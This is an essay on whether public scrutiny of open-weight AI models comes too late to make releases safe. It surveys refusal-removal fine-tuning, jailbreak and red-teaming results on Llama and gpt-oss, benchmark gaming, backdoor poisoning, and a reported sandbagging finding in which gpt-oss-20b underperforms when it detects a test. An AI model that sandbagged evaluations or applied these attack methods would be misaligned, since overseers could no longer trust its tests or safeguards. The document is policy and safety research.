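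This should not have surprised Meta, because *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) had described doing the same to Llama 2 in October 2023, six months before Llama 3 came out. The work took one processor and less than $200. The altered 70B model refused about 1 per cent of harmful requests on two benchmarks and kept its general abilities. Meta could have repeated the experiment on Llama 3 before releasing it.

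Volkov mainly added an estimate of how quickly the computing time needed to remove a model's safety training had fallen, from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. His paper came too late for the April models, but it appeared 22 days before Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, so it was available when Meta decided on that release.

### Llama 4: the version on the leaderboard

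LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site combines the votes into a score that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model 30 points ahead of another should win about 54 per cent of their contests, and a small difference in score can separate many places on the leaderboard.

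When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for the Maverick model, which put it in second place. The announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that people who downloaded Maverick soon found that it performed differently from the model on LMArena, even with the instructions Meta recommended. By 7 April, Meta had acknowledged using the experimental version for the ranking.

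On 8 April, LMArena said it was publishing more than 2,000 of the contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, Llama 4 fell from second to fifth. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also promised to tighten its policies and test the downloadable version. By 12 April, a week after release, that version ranked 32nd.

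Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental". But nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions.

LMArena could settle the question because Meta had published the weights, and the site could run the same model that other people were downloading. This is harder with a hosted model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the version on the leaderboard may differ from the one a company sells through its API.

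The same study, which appeared later in April, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Testing many versions and publishing the best score inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If 27 equal versions each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Meta's versions no doubt differed in quality, so choosing the best would also have brought some real improvement. LMArena called the researchers' account misleading and said it publishes scores only for the model that a developer releases, although Maverick had been an exception. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and submits its own models to LMArena.

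Outside testers also made mistakes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had been marking some correct multiple-choice answers as wrong because of their wording. When it accepted answers such as "The best answer is A", Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained the models on the test questions and blamed the uneven results on services that had not yet set the models up properly.

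That explanation is probably incomplete. Meta advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens (words or word fragments) at once. In a test of how well models follow long stories, with 120,000 tokens, Scout scored 15.6 per cent, Maverick 28.1 per cent and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6 per cent. Maverick was still a good model by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the organisation was tracking when it was released.

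Zuckerberg played down the episode, saying in an interview excerpted by Willison (2025) that such leaderboards are often skewed towards uses unlike what people do with Meta's products. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

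Outside scrutiny succeeded in the LMArena affair, but the affair concerned the quality of the model's answers, not its safety. Anyone choosing a model could use the corrected ranking, and nobody had to recall the model's files. An independent safety test of Scout came 13 months after release, when Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, used an AI agent to attack it. The team wrote no code. They described their goals in ordinary language, and the agent chose the attacks, ran them and sorted the results. About 85 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The researchers, who work for the agent's maker, Dreadnode, say it reduces weeks of work to hours. The attack method dates from 2024, so Meta could have tried it on Scout before release.

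### OpenAI's public challenge for gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, the day it published gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a red-teaming challenge on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, with $500,000 in prizes. Entrants had until 26 August to find previously undetected problems in gpt-oss-20b (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). Each could submit up to five, with enough detail for others to reproduce them. OpenAI suggested topics such as deception, sabotage, misuse of tools and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. Experts from several laboratories, including OpenAI, judged entries on how severe, widespread, new and reproducible the problems were.

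OpenAI's red-teaming challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and more than 600 competing teams, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a German machine-learning centre. An MCML member led one of the top 20 teams.

The number of entrants is not a good measure of how thoroughly they searched. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) notes that the competition rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. Entrants therefore had little reason to measure known problems carefully or check one another's results. They also worked on the smaller model, while OpenAI's main worst-case tests had used the larger one.

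Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for overseeing AI systems, was one of ten winners. Its paper *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares testing a model alone with testing it as an agent. When the model worked alone, a method that repeatedly refined harmful prompts succeeded 39.5 per cent of the time. When it worked as an agent, success ranged from 13 to 87 per cent depending on the action. Attacks succeeded 67 per cent of the time when the model was handing a task to another agent, but 27 per cent when it was looking up information.

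Another entry, by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., described an attack that added text to a prompt to imitate the model's own reasoning about its safety policy. They used the weights to examine the model's activations, and showed that it processed the planted text much as it processed its own reasoning. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* reports that the attack also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Because OpenAI hosts o4-mini, it could still fix the weakness that this open-weight research had exposed there for every user.

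Ndurner, who also took part, reports in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that he received an honourable mention for work on sandbagging, in which gpt-oss-20b performs below its ability when it recognises a test. The finding matters for pre-release review as well as for the model, because developers base their decisions on such tests. Apollo Research later found something similar in Meta's Muse Spark before its launch.

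Outside the competition, opinions of gpt-oss were often favourable. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b and called it exceptionally robust against ordinary jailbreaks. But they then designed an attack based on how the model reasons, which succeeded on about 85 per cent of harmful requests when they tried several wordings. With enough manual effort, they got an answer to every request they attempted.

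The 85 per cent figure also depends on a generous definition of success. The team counted any answer that contained significant harmful information, even a short one full of warnings, and said a stricter rule would give a much lower rate. Sexual content often became incoherent, which they attributed to careful filtering of the training data. They thought a company could easily protect its own product from this attack by filtering incoming prompts.

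### How versions without safeguards spread

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, in which it assumed that people would remove the model's refusals. Hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

In a larger survey of open-weight models in general, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for versions whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. It found 3,471 between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had compressed and repackaged these models 8,164 times so that they would run on ordinary computers. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of these copies. One account's profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but this does not affect copies under other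 names.

People began publishing models without safeguards much faster in November 2025, after a new tool made it possible to remove the safeguards with a single command. Before that, they had published about 89 new ones a month. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of known producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Small models, with between 3 and 8 billion weights, were the most common, making up 41 per cent of all entries.

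10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended these models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. The number of new projects began to rise in mid-2025, before the new removal tool appeared. The firm attributes the rise to a popular program that made the models easier to install. The use of models without safeguards may therefore depend more on how easy they are to run than on how easy they are to make.

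These numbers measure the supply of models and do not show how many people used them to hurt anyone, or whether those people could have done so by other means. 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword, so it will have missed models that people shared under innocent names or kept private. It used GPT-5 to sort the results, and its count includes different packages of the same model.

### Findings on newer models in 2026

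The survey also tracks how quickly people apply these methods to new models. Chinese models rose from 1 per cent of new entries in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. Producers seem to have used whatever models were available, since most of the Chinese entries came from Alibaba's widely used Qwen family. One commercial service now sells access to a version of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash without its safeguards, so customers don't need suitable hardware or the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

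In 2026, Cisco tested gpt-oss and a newer pair of models, gpt-oss-safeguard, comparing single-prompt attacks with attacks over several exchanges. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 to label content according to a policy the user supplies (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025).

| Model | Success with one prompt | Success over several exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
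| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

In Cisco's tests, the newer models were easier to attack than the originals of the same size. Cisco tested the newer models as chatbots because anyone who downloads them can use them that way. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which advises people to use the original models for chat. Cisco sells software to protect AI systems, and says that attacks would succeed less often against a product with such protection.

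For the original models, the more useful result is that attacks succeeded much more often over several exchanges than in one. Meta's red team had also found this weakness in Llama 3. A developer that reports only single-prompt results can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

### How old weights can gain new abilities

Tests at release use the training methods and tools available at the time. Anyone with the weights can apply better methods later, and the model may then do things it could not do when the developer tested it. Llama 3.1 405B is a good case for checking this because Nous Research retrained it both before and after reasoning methods became widely available.

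Nous Research released Hermes 3, its version of Meta's Llama 3.1, in August 2024. According to *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024), it scored about the same as Meta's own version on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (85.0 per cent against 86.1), but lower on a set of difficult maths problems (30.9 per cent against 36.0). In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 and described how it had trained the model to work through a problem at length before answering. Nous Research then used similar training for Hermes 4, released in August 2025, 13 months after Llama 3.1.

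| Test | What it covers | Hermes 4 without reasoning | Hermes 4 with reasoning | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 11.4 | 81.9 | 86.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 28.1 | 61.4 | 71.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 39.4 | 70.6 | 78.1 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 73.6 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 22.1 | 25.8 | 22.0 |

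These scores, in per cent, come from the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025). With reasoning, a model built on weights from July 2024 scored nearly as high in mathematics as one of the best open-weight models of May 2025. Nobody could have predicted that score from Meta's release-day tests.

The difference between 11.4 and 81.9 probably exaggerates how much the model improved after release. Hermes 4 without reasoning scored lower on MMLU than Hermes 3 did a year earlier, so it is a weak substitute for the original model. The gains from Hermes 3 to Hermes 4 with reasoning are smaller, from 85.0 to 87.2 per cent on MMLU and from 75.4 to 86.3 per cent on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. Even these comparisons are rough, because the testing methods may have differed between the two reports.

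It is also unclear how much of the ability was already in the old weights, because training examples can bring out what a model has already learned or teach it something new. The method clearly made a difference, since Cogito 405B, another company's model based on Llama 3.1 405B, reached only 40.8 per cent on AIME 2024 with reasoning. For a developer deciding whether to publish, the distinction between bringing out an ability and teaching a new one matters less than the cost. If an outsider can add an ability to the published weights for far less than the cost of building a comparable model, publication has helped make that ability available.

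The claim holds better for some abilities than for others. Reasoning more than doubled the programming score but raised the score on short factual questions by less than four points, which suggests that it helps a model use its knowledge more than it helps fill gaps in that knowledge. If the same is true of dangerous tasks, Meta's 2024 hacking results may have become outdated sooner than results from tests of obscure biological facts. The Hermes 4 scores are a good reason to repeat Meta's tests with that model, though they do not show that it is better at attacking computer networks.

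Hermes 4 added little risk in these areas because people could already download R1-0528, which scored higher on most of the tests. Even so, anyone with the Llama weights could do more than before.

### Which findings pre-release reviewers could have made

The last column of this table describes what a skilled reviewer could have done with the weights, enough time and the methods available before release. The developer may not have given anyone such access.

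| Time after release | Finding and evidence | Who found it | What changed | Possible before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 20 days | A public copy of the 70B model without refusals | An independent developer | Others no longer had to remove the refusals themselves | Yes, with a method from 2023 |
| Llama 3, 74 days | Refusals removed in minutes for under $2.50; tested on HarmBench | Volkov | The cost was public before Meta released the 405B model | Yes |
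| Llama 3.1 405B, 13 months | 81.9% on AIME 2024 after new training | Nous Research | Old weights came close to a newer reasoning model | Not with public methods |
| Llama 4, 2 to 7 days | The released Maverick differed from the ranked one and came 32nd | Users and LMArena | LMArena corrected the ranking and changed its policies | The difference, yes; the exact rank needed public votes |
| Llama 4, under 4 weeks | 27 private versions on LMArena | Singh and colleagues | They proposed limits on private testing and a ban on withdrawing scores | Yes, from LMArena's records |
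| Llama 4 Scout, 13 months | About 85% of an AI agent's attacks succeeded | Dheekonda and colleagues | Testing needed less human work | The attack, yes; the agent came later |
| gpt-oss, 21 days | More than 600 challenge entries | Teams on Kaggle | Attack methods became public; one also worked on o4-mini | Many of them singly; the variety needed a crowd |
| gpt-oss, months | Hundreds of copies without refusals | Özcan and colleagues | People could download the copies ready-made | The removal, yes; its spread, no |
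| gpt-oss, 8 months | Activations predicted actions before the reasoning began | *Therefore I am. I Think* | Written reasoning became less reliable as evidence | Probably |

The most important safety finding in the table is that refusals are easy to remove. It took only a few researchers to demonstrate this on Llama 2, and OpenAI repeated the exercise on gpt-oss before release. Large groups contributed most where the result depended on how many people took part. LMArena needed many voters to rank the released Maverick, and hundreds of teams working separately were likely to try a wider range of attacks than three reviewers with a one-hour question session.

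Some findings were new only to the public. Meta knew which version of Maverick it had entered on LMArena, and LMArena knew how many versions Meta had tested. A pre-release reviewer who noticed that the LMArena version differed from the one being released might have been bound by a nondisclosure agreement, as METR was with gpt-oss, but people who download a model after release are not.

Methods developed after release are harder to deal with, since nobody can test a model with a technique that does not yet exist. A developer can reduce the problem by testing with private methods better than the public ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but this advantage shrinks as outsiders' methods catch up.

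## What the timing implies for the many-eyes argument

Technology companies restated the many-eyes argument in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), dated 24 July. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", because a broad community can examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

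This reasoning combines three claims:

- Many eyes make the released model itself safer.
- Many eyes make later models safer, along with the defences that other people build.
- Many eyes produce better knowledge about a model than closed review does.

The timing objection is that wide scrutiny comes after a release that nobody can reverse. This most weakens the many-eyes argument as it applies to the released model, because copies are already in circulation. Late findings can still be useful, and developers can still change later models.

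### The model already in circulation

The case for open-source software assumes that finding a bug leads to removing it. *Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that users can find and patch bugs themselves, and that different users will find different bugs, leaving fewer in the code. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) cites security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that openness improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. People do not always study the code, and *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), an account of a government meeting on software supply chains, records a participant's complaint that nobody is really reviewing open-source code.

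Both of Schneier's conditions are harder to meet with weights than with code. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, point out that programmers write code for other people to read, whereas nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. Publishing the training data is of limited help because there is too much to inspect closely. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. In theory, an attacker can even plant one that provably cannot be detected by someone who has the weights. Reviewers therefore have to guess what might be wrong and test for it.

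Flaws are also difficult to repair. Developers can fine-tune a model or try to make it "unlearn" something, but Zingg and colleagues report that these methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the problem better. Only retraining the model from scratch is sure to work, and that is too expensive to do after every discovery. Even then, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt the new version.

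Scrutiny after release still has some benefits. A company that learns of a flaw can protect its own product or switch to another model. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to determined ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Zingg and colleagues also accept the many-eyes argument for the ordinary code that developers publish with a model. For example, researchers have found models on Hugging Face with malicious loading scripts, and anyone who reads such a script can warn others.

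The claim that many eyes make the released model safer is therefore reasonable for accompanying code and for flaws that harm the model's own users, but weak for deliberate misuse, because criminals can keep using the old version.

### Later models and other people's defences

Timing is less of a problem when the lesson applies to a future model. Thinking Machines gives the best example, research on why refusals are so easy to defeat. Researchers found that odd strings of text could bypass refusals, that a single direction in a model's activations largely controlled them, and that safety training mostly affected the first few words of an answer. According to the company, people understand these weaknesses only because researchers could study open weights directly.

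Hall and colleagues describe a similar benefit in computer security, where researchers routinely publish papers on how to attack a system. A flaw exists whether or not anybody has written about it. Publishing it pressures the designers to fix their system and shows other designers what to avoid.

Scrutiny of a released model can make later models safer only if developers use the findings, and they can be slow to do so. OpenAI designed its tests of gpt-oss around the risk that people would remove the model's refusals 22 months after researchers had shown that this could be done to Llama 2.

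Outsiders have also been much better at finding this weakness than at fixing it. Casper, who works in safety research, says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that it is hard to overstate how much open weights benefit the field. But he reports that the best training methods for making safeguards resist tampering usually fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. Removing hazardous biology from the training data worked about ten times better in one project he worked on. He calls that result a proof of concept, and OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data seems to have made little difference.

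Research on open weights can help attackers too. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that attacks developed with access to one model's weights sometimes work on other models, even unrelated ones. Publishing a model can therefore make closed models less safe for a time, though their developers can respond, as OpenAI could when an attack devised on gpt-oss also worked on its hosted o4-mini.

### Better knowledge than closed review

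The best argument for openness here is that it allows independent evaluation. *Increased security through open source* points out that users of open software can evaluate it themselves or hire someone they choose, so no single party decides whether the system is secure. The same is true of downloaded weights. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the gpt-oss review, but anyone who downloaded the model could test it and publish the results without that approval.

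Knowledge gained after release is still useful, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release. It is also incomplete. A software user can rebuild a program from its source and compare the two copies bit by bit, but outsiders have no practical way to confirm that a model's weights came from the published data and training code. They would have to repeat the training, which is very expensive, and Zingg and colleagues explain that a second run would almost certainly produce different weights anyway.

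Private reviewers sometimes see things that the public never does. For example, SecureBio tested the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned for biology but did not release. Open scrutiny therefore does not replace closed review, though it is more independent and easier to repeat.

Openness may improve a developer's behaviour even before outsiders examine its work. *Increased security through open source* makes this argument for software, saying that programmers take more care when others will read their code. Zingg and colleagues doubt that the effect is strong for AI models, because a developer has less to fear if outsiders are unlikely to detect the problem. The effect probably depends on how easy the problem is to detect. Users noticed within days that the Llama 4 Maverick they had downloaded was different from the one on the leaderboard, so a developer would be unwise to try that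 again. A well-hidden backdoor is much less likely to be exposed.

### A worked example with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the order of events can matter. All its inputs are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and each reviewer-week (one person working for one week) has a 0.002 probability of finding it. If reviewers work independently, the chance that n reviewer-weeks find the flaw is

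1 − (1 − 0.002)^n.

Ten people working for three weeks before release supply 30 reviewer-weeks and find the flaw 5.8 per cent of the time. A crowd supplies 2,000 reviewer-weeks after release and finds it 98.2 per cent of the time. So far, this is what an advocate of openness would expect.

Now suppose that finding the flaw before release averts 90 per cent of the harm it would have caused, because the developer can still fix or withhold the model. Finding it afterwards averts only 20 per cent, because users can protect themselves but the copies remain. The expected share of harm averted is then:

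- **Early review:** 0.058 × 0.9, or 5.2 per cent.
- **The later crowd:** 0.942 × 0.982 × 0.2, or 18.5 per cent. The first number is the chance that early review missed the flaw.

The table compares this with patchable software, where finding a flaw late averts 80 per cent of the harm, and with a much larger review before release. Rounding may make totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts.

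| Case | Averted by early review | Averted by the later crowd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 30 reviewer-weeks before release | 5.2% | 18.5% | 23.7% |
| Patchable software, 30 reviewer-weeks before release | 5.2% | 74.0% | 79.2% |
| Weights, 900 reviewer-weeks before release | 75.1% | 3.2% | 78.4% |
| Patchable software, 900 reviewer-weeks before release | 75.1% | 13.0% | 88.1% |

Scrutiny of weights is valuable even when it comes after release. With only 30 reviewer-weeks before release, the crowd that examines the weights afterward averts more than three times as much harm as the early reviewers do, so it provides most of the protection in that case.

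But adding reviewers before release makes a much bigger difference for weights. Going from 30 to 900 reviewer-weeks raises the total for weights by almost 55 percentage points and the total for software by only about nine, because patches would have dealt with most of the harm from software anyway. Raymond's advice to release early and let users find the bugs is sensible when late finds avert 80 per cent of the harm, but poor when they avert only 20 per cent.

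The extra review before release would not have to come from more people. If 870 reviewer-weeks moved from after release to before it, leaving 1,130 for later, the total harm averted would still be 78.1 per cent. If review took place only before release or only after it, about 123 reviewer-weeks before would avert as much harm as 2,000 after.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The calculation assumes that reviewers work independently, that everyone in the crowd wants to reduce harm, and that the developer acts on what early reviewers find. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time, again with invented numbers.

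| Change to the example | Harm averted with 30 early reviewer-weeks | With 900 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 78.4% |
| Early reviewers cannot see half of all possible flaws | 23.6% | 53.9% |
| Attackers do a quarter of the later work | 19.1% | 77.6% |
| Publishing a late find raises harm by 10% | −4.0% | 73.5% |
| The developer acts on only half of the early finds | 21.7% | 49.2% |

Reviewers with the same training and tools tend to miss the same flaws. For instance, people who attack models with prompts may never find the flaws that fine-tuning would reveal, however many people try. In the second row, the early reviewers can never find half of all possible flaws, but they find each of the others with probability 0.004 a week, so their average detection rate is unchanged. The later crowd has no such blind spot. With 30 reviewer-weeks, the blind spot hardly matters, because the early reviewers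 would miss most flaws anyway. If a developer hires thirty times as many people from the same background, bringing the total to 900 reviewer-weeks, the blind spot removes almost half of the gain from the larger review.

Anyone can download the weights, including people looking for flaws to exploit. If attackers do a quarter of the later work and keep what they find to themselves, they will be first to find a quarter of the flaws that the crowd finds. The third row assumes that nothing prevents the harm from those flaws. The real crowd certainly includes attackers, though their share is unknown. Casper says that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" quickly turns up some 7,000 models that people have deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Not everyone who made these models means harm, but people who do can use them.

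Defenders can also help attackers by publishing what they find. Hall and colleagues describe private reporting before publication as best practice in software, and the people who found the PHP flaws followed it. With downloaded weights, the delay achieves much less, and eventual publication may help attackers more than defenders. In the fourth row, each late find makes matters 10 per cent worse, and with only 30 early reviewer-weeks the scrutiny as a whole is slightly harmful. This is probably too pessimistic for most flaws, but it could be right for a recipe that makes a model much better at a dangerous task.

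Early review may find a flaw that the developer cannot fix. No known training method makes refusals reliably survive fine-tuning, so a finding that they can be removed applies to every open-weight model. If the model itself has a dangerous capability, the only way to avert 90 per cent of the harm may be to withhold the weights. In the last row, the developer does what is necessary half the time. The rest of the time it publishes anyway, and an early find is then worth no more than a late one. With 900 early reviewer-weeks, this reduces the total harm averted by more than a third. None of the outside reviewers of gpt-oss could have stopped its release, so the value of their findings depended on OpenAI's willingness to act.

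### Learning from each release

Thinking Machines answers the timing objection by proposing that a developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step "and let each release inform the next". Lessons that come too late to change one release can still be used in the next.

The worked example partly supports this. Suppose the next model would have the same flaw, and the crowd's 2,000 reviewer-weeks are spread evenly over a year. If the next model comes out after a year, its developer will almost certainly know about the flaw in advance. If it comes out after three months, the crowd will have put in about 500 reviewer-weeks, and there is a 63 per cent chance that it will have found the flaw. Three months is a realistic interval, since Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

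Learning from releases works best when developers leave enough time between them and when new models have the same flaws as earlier ones. It is harder when a model has new capabilities. For example, researchers can't learn how to contain a model that is good at designing pathogens by studying earlier models that aren't.

The developer must also be willing to stop. Thinking Machines says that its stages do not automatically end in open weights, and admits that it has yet to settle what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or pausing. These details matter most because if every release leads to another whatever people find, the lessons may improve the safeguards but cannot affect whether a dangerous model comes out. The earlier model, with its flaw, also remains available to download.

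### Weaker models as trials for stronger ones

A related defence is that open-weight models usually come out after closed models of similar ability, so the world has some warning. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the best closed models, and that the risks of such models are increasingly well understood. But it argues against making this gap a rule, because such a rule would make everyone else depend on a few companies for the most capable systems.

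Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* develops the idea furthest, although its author is neutral about open weights and doubts that they will be sustainable in the long run. The essay puts the best closed models about six months ahead of open ones, so if the closed models reveal a danger, people have six months to prepare. If that fails, the first disasters will probably be small, and governments that ignored the warnings will react to them. The author argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that kills two people would be enough to make governments act.

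This argument is persuasive for hacking, which is frequent and usually does limited damage, so rising harm would soon be noticeable. It is less persuasive for biological attacks, mainly because, as the author acknowledges, bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack while AI capability grows from modest to extreme. If attempts happen at random, once a year on average, the chance of none in a given six months is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. The author replies that better AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

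Even if the warning comes, it can only affect future releases. A ban on open weights after a small disaster will not remove the model that caused it, or any stronger one published since. In July 2026 UK AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, so the time to prepare may also be shorter than the essay assumes. Half a year is enough to patch many computer systems, but not to develop, test, manufacture and widely distribute a vaccine.

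Trials are therefore a good reason to release weaker models before stronger ones, but they don't justify skipping tests of the stronger ones, because the most dangerous capabilities may be ones the weaker models lacked.

### Closed models also have few testers

The signatories of the July letter are right that closed models are not safe by default. They write that such models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The developer chooses who tests a model before launch, whether it is closed or open-weight, but outsiders never get a closed model's weights, even after launch. According to AI Frontiers, auditors with the weights can look for concealed faults, such as a tendency to plant backdoors in code, before they rely on a model.

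Open-weight models therefore have an advantage in knowledge after release, but the comparison of harm also depends on what the developer can do about a late discovery. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which Casper co-wrote, contrasts two releases. The release of a closed model could be reversed when outside evaluators discovered after launch that the model was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. The release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, could not be reversed.

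If a closed model in the worked example gets the same 30 reviewer-weeks before launch but only 500 afterwards, a quarter as many as the open-weight model, and its developer can avert 80 per cent of the harm from a late find, then about 53 per cent of the total harm is averted, against 24 per cent for the open-weight model. This assumes the developer listens to outsiders and keeps the weights secure. If somebody steals them, the model has the main disadvantage of an open-weight model without the benefit of wide scrutiny.

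None of this justifies weak review of closed models. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic was conspicuously absent from the July letter and published its own position three days later. It wrote that it was not advocating a ban on open-weight models as a category, and called for required safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells closed models and competes with open ones, but applying the same requirement to both is fair. Open-weight models still need broader review before release, because their developers have fewer options afterward.

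### What delay costs, and whom it delays

Delaying a model's release to test it also does harm if people could have put the model to good use. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential technology from a few companies. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that developers who want a model they can run themselves increasingly start with Chinese ones, partly because American open releases are irregular. If American developers delay releases, many users will download a Chinese model, and CAISI found some of those far easier to hijack. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* also warns that a simple policy against open models could leave defenders less prepared.

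An incident in July 2026 gives this argument some force. After an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading closed models. The models refused requests containing real attack commands, so safeguards meant to stop attackers hindered the victim. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the company then finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself, which also kept the evidence away from outside providers.

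Commey cautions that the incident does not show that publishing more weights would have prevented the intrusion, which OpenAI traced mainly to one of its own internal research models. Commey also notes that an emergency team could keep a vetted private model or arrange special access with a closed provider in advance.

The paper's main contribution is a mathematical model of whom withholding delays. Some adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can steal a comparable model or find another way to get one. Small defenders often cannot. If group i obtains substitutes at a rate λᵢ a year, and the model's full usefulness to that group is qᵢ, then releasing it raises the group's expected capability at time t by

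ΔCᵢ = qᵢ × e^(−λᵢt).

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have no substitute at that time. In the paper's baseline, which is illustrative rather than measured, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release would add 39 per cent of the model's full usefulness for those adversaries and 50 per cent for the defenders, so withholding the model would hurt the defenders more.

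But the third group, opportunistic attackers, has few ways to get a substitute, so λ is close to zero and release gives them almost the full benefit. The same gain in capability also has different consequences for attackers and defenders, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to write, test and install a fix on every vulnerable system. Commey therefore concludes that the delay to defenders does not settle whether release is better. The answer also depends on opportunistic misuse, how quickly defenders can use the model, and irreversible losses.

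Anthropic worries that biology will strongly favour attackers. A capable model might quickly help somebody make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic wants the question answered by "rigorous pre-release testing" rather than by an assumption either way.

Delaying release for a review does much less harm than permanent withholding. At the same baseline rates, a sophisticated adversary has about a 10 per cent chance of obtaining a substitute during a six-week delay, and a defender has about an 8 per cent chance. Such a delay gives adversaries little advantage, and 150 people could complete a review of 900 reviewer-weeks in that time. If the reviewers find nothing serious, defenders get the model six weeks late, but if they do, the review may prevent a mistaken release that could not be reversed.

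Some of the strongest supporters of open models accept outside evaluation before release. AI Frontiers would, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain third-party evaluations before release and share the findings with bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American companies release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once they pass independent risk evaluations.

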